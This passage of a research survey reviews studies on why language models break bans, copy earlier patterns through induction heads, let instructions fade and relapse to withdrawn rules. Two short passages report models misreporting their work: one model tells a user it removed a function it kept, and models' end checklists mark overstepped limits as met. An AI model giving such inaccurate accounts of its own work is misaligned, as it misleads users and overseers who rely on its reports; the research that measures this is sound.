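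The two experiments still conflict on late attention, which pushed against the banned word in Rana's but towards the wrong answer in the one by Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues did their detailed analysis on base versions of Llama and Mistral and traced the late shortcuts to the base model's training, whereas Rana used a tuned model. Tuning may therefore make late attention push against a banned word. The difference could also come from the tasks, since Zhou and colleagues had models complete sentences about animals and Rana gave the model an instruction to obey. Neither study compared a model before and after tuning on the same task.

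### Training a model to obey bans

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, wrote conversations that led towards a particular subject, such as a competitor's product, and measured how often models mentioned it with and without a ban. The ban had little effect on two OpenHermes models, which are tuned versions of Llama 2. The smaller one mentioned the subject in 33% of answers without a ban and 36% with one, and the larger one in 34% either way.

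The researchers then used DPO to train both models to prefer answers that avoided the forbidden subject. After this training, a ban cut mentions from 34% to 17% in the smaller model and to 15% in the larger one. Without a ban, the rate stayed at 34%, so the models had not just become less willing to discuss such subjects. The test used pairs of subjects that did not appear in training, so the models had learned to obey bans more generally.

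This result suggests that bans are weak partly because models have had too little training in obeying them. The prompt included the subject's name both before and after training, so any priming it caused did not prevent a large improvement. But about one answer in six still broke the ban. Castricato and colleagues didn't sort their results by baseline probability, so the results don't show whether training helped as much with likely subjects as with unlikely ones.

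### From one word to long prose

Prose usually offers more ways to avoid a banned word than Rana's one-word questions do. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested bans in prose with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. The models described 194 words in Italian, in at most 30 words each. With no ban, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, kept to the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions. With the ban, it kept to them in 91.2%. The ban cut the odds of a violation by a factor of about 20, even though the prompt listed all five words.

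The larger gpt-oss-20b went from 24.7% to 72.2% when it answered directly, and reached 97.4% when it could reason before answering. Reasoning may not fully explain the last figure, because Candussio and colleagues used a repetition penalty only in that condition. This setting lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In common software, these include tokens in the prompt, and so the banned words themselves. The few remaining violations were all related forms of the banned words, a pattern such a penalty would tend to produce.

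If Gemma's 8.8% chance of a violation applied independently to every 30 words, only about 6% of 900-word essays would contain no banned words. The true figure would depend on how often the topic called for those words.

Rana's curve can't simply be applied to each word of an essay, because its minimum of 5% would mean about 50 violations in 1,000 words, even for a word the model had no reason to use. That minimum comes from questions with a single gap to fill, where the ban may give the model the answer. An em dash has a low probability at most points in a text, yet Freeburg's explicit ban, combined with the instruction against markdown, cut GPT-4.1's use of it by about two-thirds. Rana's prompts with low baselines showed no such benefit on average.

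How a user words a ban may also matter. "Do not say Paris" contains the word the model must avoid, but "do not use em dashes" refers to the mark without containing it. A ban on contrast phrases may not include any of the phrases it covers. In such cases the literal text should prime the model less, though the model also has to recognize each instance of the pattern on its own.

One-word answers also leave no room for copying, whereas one violation early in an essay can lead to more.

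## Experiments on breaking a pattern already in the text

When a user asks a chat model to drop a habit, the conversation often already contains many examples of it. The instruction has to outweigh those examples as well as any default tendency the model has.

### How an induction head copies

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. The table shows what both heads do on "a b c a b", where each letter is one token.

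| Position | Token | Record of the token before | What the induction head finds | Token it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | nothing | none |
| 2 | b | a | nothing | none |
| 3 | c | b | nothing | none |
| 4 | a | c | position 2, which comes after an a | b |
| 5 | b | a | position 3, which comes after a b | c |

If the model then writes *c*, the head finds position 4, which comes after a *c*, and makes *a* more likely. The sequence can repeat this way indefinitely.

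The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, located induction heads by showing a model strings of 50 random tokens, each repeated four times. They picked the heads that attended most to earlier copies of the token due to come next. Because the tokens were random, the model could not have relied on phrases learned in training.

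Matching and copying also let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In one test by Doan and colleagues, the prompt lists letter sequences with made-up labels, such as "X K X K: Foo" and "I Y P X: Bar", and ends with an unlabeled sequence, "U Z U Z:". Exact matching can't supply the label if the new sequence isn't in the list, but a head that matches a more abstract property, such as two alternating letters, can find "X K X K" and copy "Foo".

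When three answers in a conversation end with a bulleted summary, they give the model three similar examples. When it finishes the main text of the fourth answer, the closest matches are the ends of the main text in the first three, and a bulleted summary followed each of them.

### Why repetition feeds on itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied why repetition loops are hard for language models to leave. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then gave it a sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They ran this test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

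When the text had appeared once before, more than 90% of its tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. Their average probability kept rising with each further copy until it leveled off. Xu and colleagues called this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even in the random strings, but the probability rose faster and reached a higher level in real sentences.

Sentences that started out more probable also tended to rise in probability faster. This suggests that a model will copy its default habits more readily than an unusual pattern introduced by a user. But part of the difference may come from measuring probability instead of log-odds, since the same rise in log-odds adds far more to a probability of 10% than to one of 0.1%.

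Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut and applied it too widely. Names and set phrases often recur in a document, so copying what came next last time is usually a good guess. If so, the loops come from an error in the model's estimate of what comes next. Rewards cannot explain the effect, because the model had no post-training. The model was not reproducing a habit of human writers either, because only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text repeated the one before.

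The same paper describes a remedy called DITTO, which trains the model further on artificially repeated sentences. For each token, the training penalty is

penalty = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ is the token's probability in the current copy of the sentence, pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous copy, and λ is a number the developer chooses. The penalty is zero when pₙ equals λ × pₙ₋₁. If λ is 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. The other half of the training used ordinary text, so that the model would still repeat names and phrases where it should.

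DITTO reduced loops without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so training can reduce a model's tendency to copy, at least for whole sentences in a model of that size. But DITTO discourages repeated sentences everywhere, whereas a user who asks for no more bulleted summaries wants the model to stop copying one pattern and keep following the others.

### Switching off the parts that copy

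Doan and colleagues switched off parts of Llama-3.1-8B to test which ones cause repetition. Besides induction heads, they looked for *repetition neurons*, single units in the feed-forward networks that become more active when a text starts to loop. In 1,000 looping texts written by the model, they compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the loop began with its average activity in the 30 tokens after.

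They then measured how well the damaged model could learn from ten examples in five labeling tasks like the one with "Foo" and "Bar". The table shows how much recall (the share of patterned sequences that the model labels correctly) fell, and how the damage affected texts that would otherwise have looped.

| Parts switched off | Fall in recall | Effect on looping text |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 1.5 to 7 points | Less repetition |
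| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 38 to 68 points | Up to 40% less repetition |
| 31 induction heads, 3% of all heads | 53 to 77 points | Sharply less repetition |

Switching off the induction heads and the late neurons together cut recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Since the late neurons are about one in 1,800 of the model's neurons, a small part of the network is responsible for much of this recall.

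The damage was smaller than the recall figures suggest. With the induction heads off, the model got 3 to 38 points better at labeling sequences without a pattern, so the drop in recall came partly from a shift toward the "no pattern" label. The two kinds of sequence were equally common, so this gain offset part of the loss, and overall accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points. The effect on looping is also less specific to induction heads than it looks. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced repetition too, though by less, and switching off more than 3% of the induction heads brought some repetition back.

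These results are the best evidence that preventing a model from copying patterns harms its other abilities, because removing the components that copy would also remove much of its ability to learn from a prompt. But the harm depends on which components are removed. Switching off the middle-layer neurons reduced loops and lowered translation quality by at most 0.8 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while switching off the late neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12 points. The model wasn't told to stop repeating in any of these tests, so they don't show whether such an instruction can reduce the same neurons' activity.

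### Two ways into the same loop

Loops may start from something other than copying. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4b, a small base model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written texts and had it always choose the most likely next token. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they then built a second prompt containing only the looping phrase, written twice. The model produced the same repeated text from both prompts, so any difference inside the network had to come from how the loop began.

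After the human-written openings, the model gave the repeated phrase a high probability from its first appearance. After the bare repetitions, the probability started low and climbed steeply once the phrase had appeared twice. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head contributed to continuing the loop rather than taking the most likely way out of it. After human text, many heads each gave the loop a little support and none opposed it much. After bare repetition, a few heads provided most of the support, with scores of up to about 0.15, while others had negative scores as low as −0.18. These negative contributions grew with each cycle but were not enough to end the loop.

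The two cases differed more under random sampling. When the prompt already contained several cycles, loops that began from bare repetition stayed almost word for word the same, even when the model could sample unlikely tokens. Loops that began from human text also continued, but the repeated wording changed.

Two of the copying heads were active in both cases. After human text, they peaked only at the second cycle, when there was a repetition to copy. So a phrase can enter a text because it is already likely, then persist because the model copies it. If em dashes behave similarly, a default habit produces the first few and copying helps maintain them. The evidence for this sequence is indirect, because Mahaut and Franzon measured what the heads contributed without switching any off.

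Modern chat models rarely get stuck repeating a sentence, partly because they sample tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one. Sampling helps less with stylistic patterns, because a single different token ends a verbatim loop, while an answer can differ from the previous one in every sentence and still end with a bulleted summary.

### Telling a model to break the pattern

The Inverse Scaling Prize, the public contest behind *Inverse Scaling*, included a direct test of whether an instruction can overcome copying. In the task, called Pattern Match Suppression, one item asks for "a sequence of 6 symbols alternating between two symbols (A B)", with the condition "but ending unexpectedly". The prompt then supplies the first five symbols:

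A, B, A, B, A,

The model must choose between A and B for the last letter. B would continue the alternation, so the right answer is A. The task has 1,428 such items, and people who checked a sample agreed with every answer.

A model that guessed would score 50%, but *Inverse Scaling* reports that most of the larger models scored zero. The exceptions were two versions of GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers that people had rated highly, so tuning may have helped with this kind of instruction. The smallest models in most families did slightly better than the medium-sized ones, probably because they were worse at picking up the alternating pattern.

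These scores are a poor measure of how much the instruction achieved. They depend only on which option has the higher probability, so an instruction that cut the probability of B from 99.9% to 60% would still score zero. The contest did not compare the same items with and without the instruction. The instruction's wording is also imprecise, since C would be an unexpected ending too, although the model could choose only between A and B.

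*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* gives exact scores for PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022, at four sizes between 1 and 540 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| With one solved item, drawn at random each time | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| With one solved item, always the same | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
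| With the same solved item and its reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |

A single solved example raised the largest model's accuracy from almost zero to 24.4%, still well below chance. This gain occurred only when the example was drawn at random, and a fixed example made no difference. Perhaps some of the random examples closely resembled the test item, so the model could copy their endings. Having the models write out their reasoning helped far more, though the improvement had no simple relation to model size.

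The newest models with published results on the task appear to be from 2025. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on it, all of which can reason at length before answering, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate the longer it reasoned. Today's leading models solve far harder problems and would probably pass if they could reason first. Testing them without reasoning would reveal more about copying but would require new items, since the original ones have been online for years.

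The task also differs from an ordinary complaint in that its instruction comes before the pattern and calls for one exception at the end. A user usually complains after the pattern has built up, and wants it gone from every later answer. The user's request is more recent, which helps, but there is much more text to copy.

### Copying develops before suppression

*Copying Before Suppression* found that models learn to copy before they learn to suppress copying, and traced both abilities to particular attention heads. In its main test, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but a model that copies the most frequent name would write "John".

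Early in training, at step 2,000 of 143,000, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 32% of the time. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine further training runs with different random starting conditions or data order, reaching an average low of 28%. The model's predictions of ordinary text were improving throughout this period, so the overall measure of training progress did not reveal the problem.

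At the low point, the heads that copy the repeated name were already pushing the model toward that name. Replacing their output with an average from other sentences moved the model toward the right name at every size tested. The head that would later do most to suppress the repeated name was putting less than 1% of its attention on it. By the end of training, that head put 93% of its attention on the name and lowered the name's score by about 6 logits.

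The researchers then copied only the finished head's weights into the early model. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preference in the 160-million-parameter model, 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. The missing suppressor was a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

It is unknown why models learn to copy before they learn to suppress copying. Suppression may be useless until there is copying to suppress, or copying may improve predictions of the training text sooner. Two GPT-2 models developed the two abilities in the same order, but all the models studied in this detail are small.

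The Pythia models recovered within a few thousand steps and ended close to perfect on the task. But they learned to suppress repetition in a situation that is common in ordinary text, where a sentence has named one person twice and the other person's name should come next. This skill may not carry over to a user's request to stop.

### The pull of earlier answers

In a chat, much of the text a model can copy is its own. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *MAIGO*, using problems that a user reveals piece by piece. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 79% of problems when one message contained all the requirements, but only 53% when they arrived over several messages. With several messages, the model often committed to an answer before it had all the requirements, and its guess stayed in the conversation.

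Zheng and colleagues tested whether those early replies were the cause by replaying the last step of each conversation with all the model's earlier replies deleted and the user's messages unchanged.

| Task | Accuracy with earlier replies | Accuracy with earlier replies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Math word problems | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
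| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% |

Deleting the replies left the user's text unchanged, so the gains are strong causal evidence that the replies hurt performance. The largest gain was on calls to software tools, where wrong settings from one reply carried over into the next. The gain on Python functions could be chance, since that set has only 164 problems.

The researchers also trained the model to depend less on its own replies, using a method called *history-cleaned self-distillation*. The model writes replies in ordinary conversations. A slowly updated copy of the model then estimates the probability of each token in those replies, with the earlier assistant replies removed from its input. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, so the model learns to respond as it would without its earlier replies. For the final answer, the copy's input also includes the complete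 task restated in one place.

This training raised accuracy on the problems given piecemeal from 53% to 66%, while accuracy on problems given in one message hardly changed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reached only 55% with the same number of training steps. Training can therefore at least partly reduce a model's dependence on its earlier replies, even without a reward. But Zheng and colleagues measured correct answers, not style. The tests also couldn't show whether the trained model had become worse at tasks that require its earlier replies, such as revising a draft, because the user's messages contained all the information needed.

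In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 729 replies within 150 real ChatGPT conversations. Another model judged that 104 of the replies (14.3%) wrongly carried something over from an earlier answer. The most common error, with 39 cases, was continuing with the content or style of an earlier answer despite the user's correction or new instructions. In an example of a different error, a user asked for code that used another method of analysis, and the new code kept a setting that made sense only for the old method.

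The earlier answers in these conversations came from the original chat logs, so GPT-5.2 was mostly continuing text written by older models. Evidently, a model can copy a pattern it didn't write. This matters for users who paste in a draft from another chatbot and ask for a rewrite without em dashes.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. They conclude that the content of the answers caused the errors, not the length of the conversation. This is plausible, but the test was bound to support it. A reply cannot carry over an earlier answer that has been removed, and the researchers reran only the replies that the judge had flagged, some of which may have been false alarms.

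Their most practical result is that replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often kept the quality of new replies as high as the full conversation did, or higher. A summary preserves what an answer said but loses most of its punctuation and layout, so it should remove most of the stylistic pattern that a model could copy. Nobody seems to have tested summaries together with a request to stop a habit. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) plants a wrong solution in the conversation as if the assistant had written it, then asks for the answer. A researcher could adapt this design to test summaries by planting em dashes instead of a wrong solution.

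### Why copying cannot explain the first answer

An induction head can only copy a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Copying can therefore explain why a habit gets harder to stop as a conversation goes on, but not why a model uses an em dash for the first time in a new conversation, as in Freeburg's essays.

The first answer in a commercial chatbot is a less clear case, because a hidden system prompt comes before the user's message. If that prompt contains em dashes and bulleted lists, the model already has examples to copy. Freeburg's essays had no system prompt, so such copying cannot explain them, but it could add to the habit that users see in ChatGPT.

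## Experiments on instructions that fade or are withdrawn

The user's earlier instructions stay in the conversation and, like the model's earlier answers, can affect a new answer. An instruction that still applies can *fade*, like a ban on em dashes that works for only two drafts. *Relapse* is the opposite failure, in which a withdrawn instruction keeps its effect.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured how often models break active rules and how often they follow withdrawn ones in the same conversations. Its scripts of four to eight user messages add, change and withdraw rules such as a ban on commas or a word limit, with at most three rules in force at once. A program checks every answer against every rule, and the model's answers stay in the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obeyed 88.7% of the active rules in its first answer but only 65.3% in its eighth. It followed withdrawn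 rules 9% to 13% of the time, with no trend.

The steady relapse rate is some further evidence that simple forgetting explains fading better than it explains relapse. Even the fall in obedience may not be due to the age of the rules alone, because the scripts start with one or two rules and can build up to three, and only the longest scripts reach an eighth answer.

### How active rules fade

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." When the user gave one rule at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last answers. It fell by 38% with three rules given together and by 63% with three given one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule but 40% when rules accumulated.

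Another model judged these answers, and in a check it wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that obeyed their rule. Such errors would lower every score, but they would create a decline only if later answers were harder to judge. When a conversation grew too long for a model, the researchers used a sliding window, which may sometimes have cut off the rule.

When the user replaced one rule with another, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before. A long conversation therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a recent rule. Canaverde and colleagues scored only the active rules, so their results don't show how often models went back to the old rule.

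A common explanation for fading is that the instruction gets a shrinking share of the model's attention. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can read. If the split were even, a 100-token instruction would get 10% in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 10,000. However, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that the system prompt's share held steady while the model wrote a single answer, but fell over the conversation as a whole. The paper notes that attention and obedience declined together, but that this doesn't prove one caused the other.

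*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a stronger claim by Patel and colleagues, that attention cannot increase its focus on a task as competing text builds up. If that were strictly true, fading would be close to a fundamental limit. But attention depends on learned scores, and training can raise an instruction's score relative to the surrounding text.

Reminding models of their instructions also helps. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment, MMMT-IF, in which three models obeyed 81% of format rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised obedience by 22 points on average. The models could follow many of the rules they had been breaking, but had trouble finding them in a long conversation.

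A request to stop could be especially prone to fading, because obeying it leaves little to copy. A model that ends an answer with a required phrase can copy that phrase in the next one, but an answer without em dashes contains no visible trace of the rule. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) found that models kept following early instructions in longer recordings, and suggests that they imitated earlier answers in the transcript that complied. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but met requirements every time. Other researchers repeated the comparison on DeepSeek V4 Pro and found the reverse, with the model obeying prohibitions 39% of the time at turn 10 and never meeting the requirement. Whether prohibitions fade faster therefore seems to depend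 on the model and the rule.

### Relapse with no earlier answers to copy

Zhu tested relapse on 67 Python problems. In each scripted conversation, the user states the problem, asks for two, five or eight extra helper functions in separate messages, and then cancels the second function by name. The functions can be empty, so they are easy to include and don't affect whether the program works. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B still defined the cancelled function.

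| Functions requested | Cancelled right after the requests | Cancelled after unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 answers respectively, which puts each model's true relapse rate on this task below about 0.5%.

The scripts contain only user messages, and the model answers once, at the end, so copying from earlier answers can't explain the relapses. The model also had never carried out the request before the user cancelled it, so the experiment measures failures to apply a cancellation rather than habits that persist after one.

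The model could still copy from the user's messages. All the requests have similar wording, so after defining one function, the model may continue down the list and define the cancelled one with the rest. Zhu names copying by induction heads as a possible mechanism. Copying would help explain why relapse rises with the number of requests, but the cancelled function's position would also help explain it. The cancelled function is always second, so it comes last on a list of two but has three or six active functions after it on the longer lists. Cancelling the last function on every list would separate the two explanations.

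Overload is a less likely cause, since the model obeyed 98.3% of the rules still in force. The relapse rate was 23.3% immediately after the cancellation, and adding up to eight more turns made no measurable difference. In one relapse, the model described the cancelled function in the code as no longer needed, then told the user it had removed the function.

### Removing the old rule or adding a reminder

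Zhu's repair keeps a record of the rules outside the model. Software marks each withdrawn rule, then sends the model one new message with the task and a numbered list of the rules still in force. The model never relapsed in 2,968 answers. That was almost guaranteed, because the cancelled function's name no longer appeared in the prompt, so the model would have had to invent the name to relapse. The result still confirms that the old text causes the relapse. In a later comparison, the method lowered the average score by 3.4 points and raised the share of answers with unreadable formatting from 0.2% to 6.0%.

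A one-sentence note is simpler but less effective. The relapse rate was 13.5% without a note and 8.7% with a reminder that the user had revoked the requirement. With an irrelevant note of similar length it was 14.0%, so the reminder's content probably made the difference, although one of the statistical tests was borderline. Adding an instruction to define only the main function and the helpers still required lowered the rate to 4.7%.

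Both useful notes named the cancelled function, so the reminder helped more than repeating the name hurt. Varshney and Yadav found the opposite when they added a summary of the rules to every user message. When the summary also listed the withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow", Llama followed the withdrawn rules 38.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% in plain chat. They attribute this to priming, which Rana also found in some one-word answers. The list's format may have contributed, because a small model could easily mistake a list of rules for rules to follow.

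With a summary of only the active rules, the relapse rate was 14.8%, no better than in plain chat. Unlike Zhu's software, the summary did not replace the old messages. This suggests that Zhu's method probably worked because it removed the withdrawn rule from the model's context, not because it listed the current rules clearly.

### When old versions outnumber the current one

Models make a similar mistake with facts that change. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly gave a variable new values and then asked models for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B made almost no errors in equally long texts without such changes. When the value did change, it failed 333 times, and 331 of those wrong answers were old values of that variable.

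The network still held the current value when it answered with an old one. In a related test on user preferences, a probe of its final layer gave the current value an average probability of 85% during these failures. The old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors in several families of models, without any training.

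Guo and colleagues explain the error with a simplified one-layer transformer, in which the probability of copying a value equals the attention it receives. In the simplest case, the current value's attention score exceeds the score of each of k old values by the same amount, g. The probability of a correct answer is then

e^g / (e^g + k)

If g is 2, the model answers correctly 88% of the time with one old value in the text, 48% with eight and 10% with 64. So no fixed advantage is enough if the amount of old text can grow without limit. But to compensate, g only has to rise by the natural logarithm of k, the number of old values. With 64 old values, an advantage of about 6.2 keeps the probability at 88%, and training could teach a model to produce an advantage that large.

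Newer models seem better at ignoring old values. With 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 made no mistakes. But with logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in only 9 of 40 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Both were right every time when given the final state directly. To find the current state in those logs, a model has to work through a long chain of dependent changes, which takes much more than ignoring an old value.

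An update can also lose influence after it has taken effect. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) blocked attention to either the old or the new mention of a changed value. Immediately after the change, all eight models relied more on the new mention. Four turns later, four showed no clear preference and the other four relied more on the old mention. Zhu's cancelled functions didn't become more common with distance, so results about values may not fully apply to instructions.

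Telling a model to forget old values has little effect, according to *Unable to Forget* (2025). *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old. The paper leaves open whether this asymmetry comes from the architecture or from training, and proposes comparing copies of a model saved at different points in training.

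### Stating a rule and breaking it

A model can repeat a rule correctly and still break it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models draft research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm limits. Over six turns, the user asked for changes such as a more novel design or one more component. After most turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the limits, and the models did so almost perfectly.

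Their proposals were less faithful. The share that overstepped at least one limit ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 was. The level therefore depends heavily on the judge, and in most of the cases Opus counted, the proposal had stretched a limit but not clearly broken it. Human raters found a clear violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

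The models could easily restate the limits by copying them from the brief, which was still in the conversation. The test therefore shows that they could still read the limits, but not how much weight they gave them while writing. The user's latest requests also conflicted with the brief, so some models may have prioritized the newest message. Models broke prohibitions least often, in 2.5% of checks, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources.

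Checking a model's answer is more reliable than asking the model whether it complied. Kruthof asked the models to end with a checklist of the limits. The commercial models' checklists included 229 limits that the models had overstepped, and the models marked 223 of these as met and none as broken. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives examples of the same mismatch in reasoning models, where the written reasoning mentions a rule and the answer then breaks it.

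### Why training for obedience raised relapse

Varshney and Yadav first tried to reduce relapse by teaching a model to keep track of the rules. Asking the untrained Llama to list the active and withdrawn rules before each answer raised relapse from 10.9% to 16.2%. Its lists were correct in 0.3% of turns.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct lists and on answers that obeyed them. In a second round, the model generated its own lists and answers. The researchers kept a turn for training only if the list was exact and the answer followed every active rule and no withdrawn one.

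The trained model's lists were exact in 92% of turns for the 12 kinds of rule it had practised, and in 51% on a test that added six new kinds. On that wider test, it followed withdrawn rules 24.6% of the time, up from 13.0% before training. For the practised kinds alone, the rate was 25.8%. Its lists for those kinds were usually exact, so losing track of the rules is unlikely to be the main reason it followed withdrawn ones.

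The training examples may explain this. Most of them teach the model that rules in the conversation should shape its answers, as when an answer leaves out every comma to follow a rule. But an answer that correctly ignores a withdrawn rule looks like an ordinary answer. The model already wrote such answers most of the time, so it had little to learn from them. Because the filter removed relapsed answers from the training data, the model also never saw one marked as wrong.

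Varshney and Yadav used DPO to provide that missing lesson. They paired two of the trained model's answers to the same conversation, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that passed every check, and trained the model to prefer the second. In about 30% of the pairs, the rejected answer instead broke an active rule. Training on 931 pairs took 17 minutes and cut relapse to 9.4%. The table gives the results on the wider test, including those for versions trained on different pairs.

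| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Active rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuned on single messages with rules | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuned on lists and answers | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| Same, then 931 preference pairs | 83.4% | 9.4% |
| Same, then those pairs with half the labels swapped | 84.9% | 24.2% |
| Same, then only pairs about active rules | 88.1% | 28.4% |
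| Same, then only pairs about withdrawn rules | 82.7% | 14.2% |

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half the pairs cancels out the preference but keeps the text and the amount of training the same. A model trained on these pairs relapsed about as often as before, so the improvement came from the preference and not from the extra training. Training only on pairs about active rules increased both obedience and relapse, which is the best evidence that training a model to obey rules can also make it obey withdrawn ones.

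Much of the repair only undid damage from the fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the whole process, the relapse rate ended at 9.7%, against 12.4% for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, fine-tuning lowered the relapse rate only from 23.0% to 22.0%, and training on the pairs then lowered it to 14.4%. Varshney and Yadav did not train either original model directly on the pairs, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning was needed.

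### What the repair implies about a limit

Preference training changed the network's weights but not its architecture. The retrained model still predicts one token at a time with the withdrawn rule in its context, but it follows that rule less often, so models of this kind need not relapse at the original rate. The result fits the reward account's claim that tuning seldom teaches models what to do in these cases. It also shows that ordinary training to follow instructions can make relapse worse.

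Training on the pairs also cut relapse by more than half on both bans on digits and required numbers of sentences, although neither kind of rule appeared in the training. Many of the fine-tuned model's relapses involved these rules.

However, Varshney and Yadav counted relapse only for patterns that the model rarely produces unasked. They left out bans on particular words because the model's answers satisfied such a ban about 95% of the time even without it. Their results therefore don't show whether the same training would work against a strong default habit, where resistance should be greatest according to the prediction account. The model was also still unreliable after the training. Only 37.0% of the test conversations had no errors of either kind, up from 29.0% for the original model.

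The repaired model also did worse on other tests. On IFEval, a standard set of single messages with checkable instructions, its score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where rules accumulate and the user never withdraws any, its score at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Most of this loss came from the fine-tuning, which lowered the scores to 66.7% and 35.1% before training on the preference pairs lowered them slightly further.

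Varshney and Yadav recovered most of the loss by averaging the weights of the original and repaired models. The averaged model scored 70.6% on IFEval and 40.7% on Multi-IF, and obeyed 88.5% of active rules. But its relapse rate was 15.2%, so averaging removed the repair's improvement on relapse.

Those versions of the model show a trade-off, but this does not show that every model must have it. The training covered only 12 kinds of formatting rule, and narrow training often harms other skills. Mixing in more varied instructions might prevent the loss, but the researchers did not try this. Zhu's two stronger models did not relapse, which also suggests that a model can follow many kinds of instruction and still drop one on request, though cancelling an empty function is an easy test.

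## Evidence from reward models, preference data and training stages

Because companies keep most of their training private, evidence about where habits come from is mostly limited to open datasets and models. The best-studied habit is a contrast that rejects one thing in order to assert another, as in "a plan rather than a promise" or "not a bug but a feature". Researchers have looked for its source in three ways:

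- They compare the answers that judges chose with the ones they rejected, to see whether the contrast is more common in the chosen answers.
- They edit the contrast out of a text and check whether a reward model's score falls.
- They give the same prompts to copies of one model from successive training stages, and look for the stage at which the contrast becomes more common.

The reward account holds only if judges favor the contrast, the reward model learns that preference, and tuning transfers it to the chat model.

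### How common the contrast has become

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted "rather than" in 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. The rate of "X, not Y", corrected for false matches, rose even more steeply, but "instead of" became about a third less common.

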